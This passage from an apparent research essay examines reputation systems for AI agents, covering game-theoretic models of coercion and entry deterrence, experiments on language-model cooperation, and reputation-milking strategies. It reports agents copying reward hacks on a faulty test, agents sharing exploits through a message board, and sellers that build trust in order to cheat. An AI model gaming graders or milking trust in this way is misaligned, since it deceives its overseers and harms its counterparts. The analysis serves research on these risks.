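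A record also has to be secure for an agent to have a reason to protect it. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents*, 2026), the legal scholar Wulf Kaal argues that the risk of losing a good record can discourage misconduct, but less so if a mistake or an interested party may destroy the record anyway. Similarly, an agent that expects to keep its record may do better to accept a temporary shutdown than to resist and risk losing the record, but the prospect of an indefinite shutdown can reverse that incentive. On the registries that Xiong and colleagues studied, an attacker could ruin a good score for a few cents or less, so an honest agent could not count on keeping it.

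### The burden on newcomers and the return of a central authority

Critics object that stakes and fees burden honest newcomers as well as cheats. A stake that grows with an agent's business burdens newcomers less than a flat entry fee, because those with few customers deposit little. It still favours agents with rich owners, who can tie up money more easily. Dues have a similar effect, since a newcomer must get through a period of poor treatment before it can compete on equal terms.

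*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) offers a way to limit losses without requiring sellers to put up a stake. Agents state how much they are willing to trust one another with, and a payment goes through only if a chain of such trust connects the buyer to the seller. Suppose honest agents have extended two links of trust, each worth 10, to a dishonest group. Even if the group creates thousands of false identities that trust one another without limit, honest buyers can never have more than 20 at risk with it at one time. Each payment reserves part of this trust. If the buyer reports a bad outcome, that part is permanently lost; otherwise, it becomes available again. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, losses stayed within the limit.

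Even this system needs a small set of agents that everyone trusts from the start, and a new seller pays one of them a fee for its first link. The fee is another form of newcomer's dues, and these agents control entry.

Other remedies also bring back some central authority. Once-in-a-lifetime identifiers need an intermediary to check who is applying. Friedman and Resnick noted that a bond needs someone to rule on whether its owner misbehaved, and saw this as a drawback on the internet, where many people distrust such authorities. Governments may fill part of this role. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, the US senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents. Such a registry could make re-entry much harder, but whoever ran it could also keep honest agents out. Blind signatures would not prevent that, because they hide which identifier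 an applicant uses but not who applied.

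## The case that reputation can reward coercion

A lasting record deters cheating because other agents stop trusting an agent that has cheated. But if the record shows that an agent has carried out every threat it made, its next counterpart may decide that refusing is hopeless and give in. The same lasting identities that protect agents from fraud may therefore make coercion more profitable.

The two cases differ in how resisting affects an agent's immediate payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma and the donation game, withholding cooperation from a defector raises that payoff. But when a bargainer demands 8 of 10 units and will not lower its demand, its counterpart gets 2 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so self-interest favours giving in.

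### A small chance of facing a fighter

Economists studied reputations for toughness with the chain-store game, which Reinhard Selten devised. A monopolist has shops in several towns. In each town in turn, a different rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and the monopolist then either shares the market or fights a price war. These payoffs are one example:

| | Rival | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
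| Rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Rival enters, monopolist shares | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rival enters, monopolist fights | −0.5 | −1 |

Selten showed that the monopolist can't frighten off later rivals by fighting the first few if everyone is rational and knows the payoffs, even though this seems the obvious strategy. In the last town the monopolist has nobody left to frighten, so it shares the market, and this reasoning carries back to the first town. Cooperation fails in a social dilemma with a known last round for the same reason.

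*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds the assumption that rivals see a small chance, say 10%, that the monopolist enjoys fighting and will always do it. An ordinary monopolist can imitate this type. If it shares even once, rivals learn that it is ordinary, all the remaining ones enter, and it earns nothing more. Fighting costs it 1 but keeps later rivals out, and it earns 2 in each town they stay out of.

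With these numbers, no rival enters while at least four towns remain, including its own. The third-to-last rival does enter, because an ordinary monopolist with so little left to protect would fight only a third of the time. The chance of a fight is 10% plus a third of 90%, or 40%, so the rival's expected payoff from entering is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the monopolist does fight, the chance that it is a true fighter rises to 0.1/0.4, or 25%, and the next rival is indifferent between entering and staying out. In a chain of 20 towns, the first 17 rivals stay out, and an ordinary monopolist collects 34 in those towns without fighting.

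When n towns are left, a rival stays out if the chance that it faces a true fighter exceeds 0.5 to the power n. With ten towns left, even a chance of one in a thousand is enough to keep it out.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reached much the same result by changing what rivals are unsure about. In its model, the monopolist certainly loses money by fighting, but rivals think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone. The paper also calculated a limit on how many rivals would ever challenge a monopolist that always fights. Suppose a rival earns 0 if the monopolist fights and 1 if it shares, and every rival could earn at least 0.75 elsewhere. If rivals initially put the chance of the fixed rule at about one in a thousand, at most four enter, however many markets there are. At one in a billion, the limit is still only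 14.

Two of their findings matter for software agents. First, a reputation is more valuable the more often its owner can use it, so an agent that handles thousands of negotiations under one identity has more reason to build a reputation for toughness than one that handles ten. Second, because the threat usually works, the monopolist rarely has to carry it out. A record of its actions might therefore contain very few fights and give little sign of how much it gained from being feared.

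Kreps and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in this approach. Reputation is powerful in their model partly because a single concession destroys it. They also suspected that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the initial doubt cleverly. Milgrom and Roberts noted that the same kind of model had been used to explain behavior in prisoner's dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds, where people often cooperate although Selten's logic implies they should not. An agent benefits from imitating whichever type others already suspect it might be, whether a committed cooperator or a fighter.

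Software may make the second suspicion easy to create, because an owner can instruct an agent never to accept less than 8, and a counterpart that cannot see the instructions has to allow for that possibility.

### When both sides can hold out

The rivals in the chain-store game each act once, so none of them has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also analysed a single rival that returns repeatedly and might be a type that always enters. This game becomes one of chicken, in which both sides accept losses in the hope that the other will give up first. They concluded that the power of a reputation depends on whether one's opponents are also trying to build one.

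Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, based a theory of bargaining on reputation for obstinacy. Two parties divide a sum, and each may be an obstinate type that never lowers its demand. A rational bargainer imitates the obstinate type, because once it shows any flexibility, the other side will hold out until it concedes the opponent's full demand. The negotiation becomes a war of attrition in which each side threatens only to keep waiting, which is the mildest form of pressure.

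Suppose that obstinate types on both sides demand 8 of 10 units, that each party has a 10% chance of being one, and that a payoff loses 3% of its value per day. By giving in, a bargainer gets 2, so each day of waiting costs it 3% of 2, or 0.06. By waiting, it has some chance λ per day that the other gives in first, which would bring it 8 instead of 2. It is willing to do either if

6λ = 0.06,

so each side gives in at a rate of 1% per day. As the days pass without a concession, each becomes more convinced that the other is obstinate. After about 230 days they are both certain, and any rational bargainer has given in by then.

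Giving in on the first day is as good as any other plan, so each rational bargainer expects only 2 units, when they could have had 5 each. The two never agree if both are obstinate, which has only a 1% chance of happening, but delay is so wasteful that on average more than 6 of the 10 units are lost.

The outcome is very different when only one side can have a reputation. Abreu and Gul cite an earlier result by Roger Myerson, in which one bargainer may be obstinate and the other is known to be rational. If the two can make offers in quick succession, they agree almost at once on the obstinate type's terms, however unlikely that type was at the start. Levin's lecture notes, *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006), explain that a patient player's reputation tends to determine the outcome if it is the only one, whereas neither player wants to concede when both have reputations.

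A greedier demand also hurts the party making it when both sides can hold out. In an example with the same 10% chances and equal patience, one side's obstinate type demands 8 and the other's demands only 6. The party facing the demand of 8 would get 2 by giving in, so it loses little by waiting. The party demanding 8 could get 4 immediately by giving in, so it loses twice as much each day it waits. In Abreu and Gul's equilibrium, the greedier side gives in at the start 68% of the time. If rational, it expects 4, and its more moderate opponent expects about 4.7.

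Abreu and Gul also considered the case where many different obstinate demands are possible and the chance that either side is obstinate shrinks towards zero. Delay then disappears, and the shares depend on patience. Two equally patient bargainers get half each, while one that discounts the future twice as fast as its opponent gets a third. So in this theory a reputation for toughness is a large advantage against a party that has none, but tends to give neither side an advantage when they are equally matched.

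People behave roughly as the model predicts. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested it in the laboratory and found that subjects imitated the obstinate types the experimenters had introduced. But subjects made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the theory predicts, so real bargaining may be even more wasteful.

A public reputation can also hurt an agent that negotiates with several parties at once. In *Reputational Spillovers*, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) modelled a central party bargaining with two counterparts, all of whom could see every concession. If the central party gives in to one, it shows the other that it is flexible. The central party never did better than it would have in two separate negotiations. It did worse when its reputation for toughness lay between those of its counterparts, and the weaker counterpart gained.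 The chain store, by contrast, benefits from a public record because its rivals have no records of their own. A party at the centre of several tough negotiations may prefer to keep them private.

### What happens when counterparts can leave

Supporters of partner choice have a simple reply to all this, which is that nobody has to deal with a bully. Suppose a fair bargainer gets 5 of 10 units in every deal. A coercer demands 8 and threatens to wreck the deal if the other side refuses, which would leave both with nothing. Its record is public, and 90% of the counterparts that stay give in. It expects 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from each of them. If a share q of counterparts see the record and leave before bargaining starts, the coercer's expected payoff falls to

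7.2(1 − q).

This is less than 5 once q exceeds 1 − 5/7.2, or about 31%.

| Counterparts' situation | Coercer's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Know the record but cannot leave | 7.2 |
| Know the record, and 20% leave | 5.8 |
| Know the record, and 50% leave | 3.6 |
| Don't know the record, and 90% give in anyway | 7.2 |
| Don't know the record, and 50% give in | 4.0 |

If counterparts cannot leave, the coercer's record can only help it. If they never learn of the record, none of them leave in advance, but they also have less reason to believe the threat. Coercion then beats fairness only if more than 62.5% of them give in. Hiding records could therefore help or hurt a coercer, depending on how convincing its threats are on their own.

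The 90% figure is an assumption, and it is probably too high if the counterparts are people. *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) reports that people in ultimatum experiments refuse demands for more than 80% so often that proposers would earn more by demanding less. The coercer may also lose something by carrying out threats. If it loses 3 each time it punishes a refusal, it expects 6.9 from each counterpart that stays, and coercion stops being profitable once 28% leave.

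The threshold also depends on where counterparts go when they leave a coercer. If there are as many fair bargainers as coercers and the fair ones can take on the extra business, each fair bargainer earns 5(1 + q), and fairness earns more than coercion once q passes 18%. But a coercer with a long queue of newcomers can replace every counterpart that leaves, so it loses very little when they go.

Victims who are free to leave may still stay. Suppose the time and trouble of leaving reduce a victim's payoff by 1 unit, and its next partner is chosen at random. It gets 5 from a fair partner and 2 from another coercer, so before subtracting that 1 unit, switching gains it an average of 3 times the share of fair partners. Leaving is worthwhile only if more than a third of the other agents are fair. Where coercion is already common, victims may as well stay, as some learners in the partner-choice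 experiments did with defectors.

### Which conditions favour restraint

Bargaining theory supports the argument from exit if the alternative is good enough. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, found that obstinacy can lose all its effect when opting out is better than accepting the inflexible demand. Rational bargainers then gain nothing by imitating an obstinate type, because their opponents would leave, so they reveal that they are rational as soon as possible. A similar result holds if only one side has an outside option. In the example above, an outside option worth more than 2 would be enough.

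Heggedal and colleagues tested this with people who made alternating offers over a sum that shrank by 10% each round. Some opponents were robots that always demanded 70%. When subjects could leave with a third of the sum, slightly more than the robots would concede, they imitated the robots much less and agreed sooner. But in sessions without robots, where subjects had no common idea of what a stubborn bargainer would demand, the option to leave did not reduce imitation of stubborn bargainers. Subjects also left more often than the theory predicts, apparently because they disliked unequal offers enough to give up money. As a result, bargaining was no more efficient than without the option to leave.

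A coercer that needs its victims as trading partners loses when they leave, but one that wants to keep competitors out of a market, or off a shared resource, gains. Milgrom and Roberts found that when rivals have better opportunities elsewhere, the monopolist becomes more willing to fight and fewer rivals enter. Fighting is more profitable against rivals that are easily deterred, because each one that stays away leaves the monopolist a market to itself.

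Leaving also fails to protect the victim if the coercer can still carry out its threat afterward. Suppose the coercer can destroy 3 units of the victim's property whether or not the victim stays. A victim that leaves for a fair deal worth 5 gets 5 − 3 = 2, the same as it would get by giving in. If the threatened loss is larger than 3, the victim does better by giving in.

Potential partners also need to be able to see the threats. A victim that gives in completes the deal, so a record of only completed deals would make a successful coercer look like a reliable partner. The record would also have to include the coercer's demands, its threats and what it did to agents that refused.

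Even a complete record may not restrain a coercer if observers do not care what it did to others. Later rivals in the chain-store game only learn to avoid a fight; they do not resent the monopolist for fighting earlier ones. Observers that disapprove can make coercion not worthwhile. In the example, coercion brings at most 2.2 more per counterpart than fairness does, so it is not worthwhile if the coercer loses more than 2.2 in other business for each act, even when its victims are trapped. For this to happen, the assessment rule must count an extortionate demand as an offence and a refusal of one as justified. Under a rule that marks down both parties to every failed deal, a victim that resisted would damage its own reputation, as a donor does under image scoring when it refuses to help a defector.

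Finally, whether a victim should refuse depends on whether later coercers learn of the refusal. A victim that refuses gives up 2 now. If nobody else learns of this, it gains nothing and should give in. But suppose later coercers see the refusal and offer it an equal split. It then gains 3 in every later deal, which is worth 3γ/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. Refusing is better if this total exceeds 2, which requires γ above 0.4. Public refusals therefore let patient victims build a reputation for resistance, though coercers that refuse to back down may then draw them into the long and wasteful contests that Abreu and Gul described. Public concessions mark an agent as an easy target. Newcomers have no record of resistance, so a market where agents can easily take new names may give an established coercer a steady supply of victims.

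## Do language models use reputation as the theory requires?

Reputation can restrain self-interested agents only if they treat partners with good records better than those with bad ones, and protect their own records when future dealings are valuable enough. The evidence that language models do both is mixed. Gossip produced high cooperation in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but plain records of past actions produced much less in CoopEval, the broadest comparison so far.

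### Reputation against its alternatives

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and two other social dilemmas. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Undercutting a $5 rival by $1 therefore earns $6 instead of $5, and sellers who reason the same way at each lower price end up at $2. In the public goods game, three players each have one unit to keep or contribute. The total contributed grows by half, and all three players share it equally. A contributor gets back only half a unit from its own unit, but all three players gain if they all contribute.

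The models played each game once, then repeatedly with the same partner, and then with a new partner every round. With new partners, they saw what the partner had done in its last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners. In all the repeated games, the models were told there was an 80% chance of another round. They made more than 50,000 decisions in total, though each combination of models and game ran only three times.

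In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last two rows show mediators and contracts, the other arrangements in the study.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
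| Same, plus records of earlier partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Same partner every round | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Records helped considerably in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, only slightly in the public goods game, and not at all in the traveller's dilemma. Reputation is hard to use in the public goods game because an agent that stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts the other contributor.

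Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all these arrangements, as long as further rounds are likely enough in those where the game repeats. Theory therefore doesn't predict these gaps, which must come from how the models used the arrangements.

In the public goods game, the gains from a good reputation did not make up for the contributions needed to earn it. In the first round, when no model had a record, all the models except the two Gemini models kept their unit at least half the time. With partners' records visible, Gemini with reasoning scored 0.01, hardly better than if everyone had defected, while Qwen scored 0.44.

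### How mediators and contracts work

A mediator acts for any player that delegates its move, following a published rule that depends on how many players delegate. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Under this rule, player B never does worse by delegating than by acting alone, whatever player A does. If A delegates, B gets 2 by delegating too, but at most 1 by acting alone, because the mediator then defects for A. If A acts alone and B delegates, the mediator defects for B, which is B's best reply.

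A contract attaches payments to actions and takes effect only if all the players sign it. Suppose that a player who defects must pay the other 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns only 1 because the two payments cancel. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does, and any payment above 1 point would have the same effect.

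In CoopEval, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the agents then voted for every proposal they approved of. The winning proposal was usually sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made delegating an equilibrium, and the group often needed only one good proposal. Mediators did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to a good mediator.

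Contracts can also redistribute money, so the split may be unequal even when the average is high. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.56.

Under a reputation system, an agent has to guess how strangers will interpret its record and whether they will act on it, whereas an agent that has signed a good contract doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that this difference may explain the ranking. Uncertainty about other players appeared in 58% of the models' written reasoning under reputation, far more often than under the other arrangements. Tewolde also warns that the study compared particular implementations, and that a better-designed reputation system might rank higher.

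Contracts need someone to enforce payments, and mediation needs an intermediary that the players trust to follow its rule. Where neither exists, reputation may still be the best option.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most. The score rose to 0.99 for repeated play with the same partner and to 1.00 for both mediators and contracts, but fell to 0.02 for single games. They could not run this simulation for reputation, because agents change partners every round and the results cannot be broken down into match-ups between particular models. It is therefore unknown whether reputation would reach similarly high scores once the models that use it badly had disappeared.

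### Where the models departed from the theory

When records were visible, agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Under all the standard assessment rules, an agent that has helped a partner in good standing should be treated at least as well as one with no record.

What matters for incentives is the gap between how agents treat cooperators and how they treat defectors. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs 1 point and a partner's cooperation is worth 2. If partners look only at an agent's last action, cooperating pays only if it raises the next partner's probability of cooperating by more than

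1/(0.8 × 2) = 62.5 percentage points.

A gap of about 26 points is enough if partners hold a defection against the agent for all three rounds in which they can see it. The models punished partners that had just defected, defecting against them 80–100% of the time. But they also sometimes defected against cooperators, which reduced the reward for a good record.

If blank records earned better treatment than good ones, even honest agents would gain by re-entering under new names, and newcomers would be favored rather than put at a disadvantage. However, the only agents without a record were those in their first round, so the models may have started out cooperative and become less so as defections accumulated. An experiment that introduced new agents halfway through could separate the two explanations.

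A lower chance of future rounds also seemed to help, as did a shorter history. Tewolde and colleagues varied both in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Chance of another round | Visible rounds | Partner's record | Same, plus records of earlier partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 3 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 3 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 80% | 2 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

All three probabilities exceed the threshold c/b, which is 0.5 in this game, so the theory doesn't predict that cooperation will decline as the probability rises. Cooperation declines steadily only when agents see their partner's record alone.

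Some of this decline may come from the scoring. Because later rounds count for less, the first round makes up about 30% of the score when the chance of another round is 70%, but only about 10% when it is 90%. After the first round, every partner had either cooperated or defected, and the models cooperated less with both kinds than with partners that had no record. If this was also true in the prisoner's dilemma alone, cooperation must have dropped after the first round. A lower chance of further rounds would then raise the score even if the agents behaved the same way. Cooperation rates for each round would show how much of the decline comes from a change in behavior.

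Seeing more history can also reduce cooperation between agents that keep the same partners, even though an agent can ignore what it doesn't need. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models in four games of up to 500 rounds and let them see between 0 and 80 past rounds. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

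In the trust game, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented mutual cooperation, and much of the lost cooperation returned. The content of the history, rather than its length, was therefore the main cause of the decline. The agents' behavior is less irrational than the paper's title suggests, because an agent whose partner has apparently cooperated 78 times has good reason to cooperate. A long history of real play keeps old defections visible, which makes it harder for either side to resume cooperating. But most of the declines appeared with histories much longer than the two to four rounds in CoopEval, so they can only partly explain CoopEval's results.

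Liu and colleagues also found that agents often cooperated more when they chose without reasoning step by step. In the game where the difference was greatest, Llama 3.3 70B with 80 visible rounds cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 7% of the time with it. This complicates Zhu and colleagues' claim that reasoning helps models cooperate when cooperation is in their interest.

In theory, agents need the records of earlier partners to recognise justified refusals, but adding these records in CoopEval lowered the average score. Most of that drop came from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents scored higher with the fuller record in two of the five settings and lower in three, so the evidence of harm is weak, but there is no sign of the predicted benefit.

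One likely reason is that the models had the information but no rule for using it. In a two-player game with three visible rounds, the fuller record has seven entries instead of three, and with four rounds it has fifteen instead of four. The agent has to work out from these entries who deserved what. Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge actions in a three-player game and found that by default both approved of cooperation and disapproved of defection almost regardless of whom the action affected, as image scoring does. When the researchers explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free-riding, and that defection can sometimes be acceptable, the models became more willing to approve of punishing agents with bad reputations.

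### Raw records and ready-made judgements

In ALIGN, most models cooperated more than 90% of the time when they could gossip. CoopEval's agents cooperated far less, but the two experiments differed in many ways.

| | CoopEval, prisoner's dilemma with records | ALIGN, donation game with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Six different models | Nine copies of one model |
| What agents see | Actions and payoffs in recent rounds | Recipients' judgements, kept permanently |
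| Benefit divided by cost | 2 | 5 |
| Discount factor | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Moves | Both players at once | One donor at a time |
| Instructions | Maximise total points | Be self-interested and far-sighted, with advice on equilibria |

The payoffs could account for a large part of the gap. The share of agents that must respond to reputation for cooperation to be worthwhile, c/(γb), is about 20% in ALIGN and 62.5% in CoopEval. Cooperation could therefore be worthwhile in ALIGN even if many agents ignored reputation, while in CoopEval a few models that used records badly might have been enough to prevent this. The mixed population made that more likely, because agents could not count on others to interpret records as they did.

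The longer horizon is a less obvious explanation, since a higher chance of future rounds did not increase cooperation in CoopEval. In ALIGN, however, Zhu and colleagues found that cooperation generally rose with the discount factor.

Another possibility is that language models use judgements more readily than raw records. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models a judgement of a scripted partner before 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The label, supposedly based on a questionnaire, described the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated more with partners labelled cooperative (58.5% overall) than with those labelled competitive (33.4%).

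In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, language models also used the partner's reputation label more than people did. The effect size of reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.66 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Claude and 0.14 for Gemini, but only 0.02 for people in an earlier version of the experiment. Newer models, including GPT-5.2, relied mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation. GPT-5.2 also took part in CoopEval, so the weak results there do not mean that it ignores reputation. However, the partners in de Melo and colleagues' experiment did not know the model's own reputation, so the experiment did not test whether models protect their own good reputation.

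ALIGN's results support the same explanation, since its digits worked much better when agents agreed on what they meant. But in Vallinder and Hughes's study, some populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet developed cooperation using only raw records, although those agents also inherited strategies from successful predecessors.

The instructions may matter too. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found in *SODE* that small reasoning models tended to pursue short-term gains, but several became more reciprocal after a brief reminder to maximise their total payoff over all rounds. CoopEval's agents already had the goal of maximising total points, so a reminder might have helped them less.

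Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, models and instructions, and changing only what agents see. One group would see the raw record, a second would see the same record with a good or bad label that a program assigns using simple standing, and a third would see the written judgements of earlier partners. Each version would run in mixed populations and in populations of a single model. If the labels raised cooperation even in mixed populations, the models' main difficulty would be interpreting records. If cooperation rose only in single-model populations, the difficulty would be predicting how other models respond. If neither change helped much, researchers could then raise the benefit of cooperation to ALIGN's level.

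It would also help to tell some agents that nobody will see their next action, as SODE does. Even an agent that cooperates often is not protecting its reputation if it cooperates just as often in private as in public.

### When a record of misconduct spreads it

Reputation theory assumes that an agent that learns of another's misconduct will avoid or punish the offender, but the agent may instead copy the offender. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this possibility in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The misconduct was reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how work is graded to get a passing score.

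The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade code tailored to the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them.

When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but seeing an accepted cheat also increased cheating in every other OpenAI model tested. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

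Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised its author. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. A record that correctly identifies misconduct can therefore still spread it, perhaps by showing agents how to do it.

Warnings from honest teammates, which resemble gossip, worked better when they came before the system's verdict. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82% copied one the system had accepted.

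Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat in each. Every agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents gave warnings, it reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But when the networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

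Similar behaviour has appeared outside these experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that learned exploits from one another through a message board. It adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged cheating more than it caused it.

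Vaid's task was not a social dilemma, because cheating took nothing from teammates. Agents also could not refuse to work with a cheater. And they learned a working way to cheat that they might not have found themselves, whereas players in a prisoner's dilemma already know how to defect. These results therefore can't show that records of defection spread defection.

CoopEval's results may have another explanation. The fuller records showed agents more defections, including many by third parties, and the models may have taken them as evidence of how everyone plays. This would explain why they were wary even of partners that had cooperated. Researchers could test this by pairing agents with a partner that has always cooperated and varying only how often unrelated agents in the record defected. An agent that follows simple standing would cooperate in every case, while one that copies what it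 sees would defect more often as those defections increased.

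## Do agents build trust in order to exploit it?

An agent that learns the value of a good reputation may also learn reputation milking, which means behaving well until others trust it and then exploiting that trust for a larger gain. This is harder to prevent than ordinary cheating because the agent's record looks best just before it cheats.

### Five openings for a dishonest seller

Designers of reputation systems often tested them against simulated sellers that cheated at random. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) objected that a profit-seeking seller would choose when to cheat. They described five weaknesses that such a seller could exploit.

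| Opening | How the seller profits |
|---|---|
| Exit | A seller about to leave the market no longer needs its good name, so it cheats as much as it can |
| Re-entry | A seller with a bad record opens a new account |
| Initial window | Buyers who rely only on their own experience cannot avoid cheats until they have found sellers they trust |
| Reputation lag | A seller goes on cheating until the first bad ratings appear |
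| Value imbalance | A seller earns good ratings on small honest sales, then cheats on a very large one |

In Kerr and Cohen's simulated market, an honest seller kept a quarter of the price as profit, while a cheat shipped nothing and kept all of it. Suppose a seller makes 20 honest sales at $5 each and then cheats on one at $500. It earns $25 from the honest sales and $500 from the fraud, and 95% of its ratings are still positive. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (Gaur and Sharma, 2011) proposed changing a seller's reputation after each sale in proportion to the sale's value. A seller would then need a history of large honest sales before buyers trusted it with another large one.

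Kerr and Cohen tested planned attacks on five reputation systems in a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed the attack under test. Buyers discovered a fraud 14 days after paying, and they always rated sellers honestly. Zhang (2012) reports in *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* that combinations of attacks defeated all five systems. The attackers did not need to know which system the market used. Kerr and Cohen acknowledged that critics might find so many cheats unrealistic, but argued that successful cheating would attract more cheats.

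Basic Trunits, one of the five systems, makes sellers stake reputation instead of money. A seller needs enough "trust units" to cover the value of each sale, and loses those units if it cheats. This stops a seller that has made only small sales from committing a large fraud. But a seller whose business stays the same size keeps earning units it doesn't need, and it can cheat until the surplus is gone without losing any honest business.

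### When bad ratings arrive late

Suppose a seller earns 4 per round by selling good products honestly and 6 by passing off poor products as good. Once buyers have exposed it, the seller can only sell poor products for what they are, which earns 1. If exposure follows n rounds of cheating, a dishonest seller gets 6 for n rounds and 1 in every round after that. With a discount factor of γ, honesty pays if

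4/(1 − γ) ≥ 6(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 4 ≥ 6 − 5γⁿ, or

γⁿ ≥ 0.4.

If exposure takes one round, a discount factor of 0.4 is enough to keep the seller honest. If it takes three rounds, the discount factor has to be at least 0.74, and if it takes fourteen, about 0.94. A market can therefore make honesty more attractive by publishing ratings sooner. The calculation assumes that an exposed seller is stuck with an income of 1, so the result depends on how hard it is to get a new identity.

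A seller who knows which round is the last earns more by cheating in it, whatever the discount factor. The table shows total undiscounted earnings over ten rounds, assuming buyers trust the seller until they see a bad rating.

| Seller's plan | Exposure after one round | Exposure after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 40 | 40 |
| Cheat from the start | 15 | 25 |
| Cheat only when exposure would come too late | 42 | 46 |

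Milking is the best plan in both columns. Slow ratings make it more profitable because cheating is then as safe in each of the last three rounds as it is in the final one.

### Cheating in cycles

A seller can also exploit its reputation without leaving the market. Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, studied a "con-man" that cheats whenever its trust score reaches a chosen level and then behaves well until the score recovers. They proved that it can do this indefinitely under four of the five trust models they examined.

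One widely used kind of model scores an agent as (honest deals + 1) / (total deals + 2). After a fraud, the con-man needs nine honest deals to get back to a score of 0.9, however often it has cheated before. With the payoffs above, nine honest sales and one fraud earn 42, compared with 40 for ten honest sales. The con-man comes out ahead only if buyers treat it normally while its score recovers. If they cut its income to 1 per deal during those nine deals, the cycle earns 15.

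In a sense the score is accurate, since an agent scored at 0.9 cheats in one deal out of ten. Buyers are harmed when they treat every agent above a certain score as safe, or when a con-man cheats only in the largest deals.

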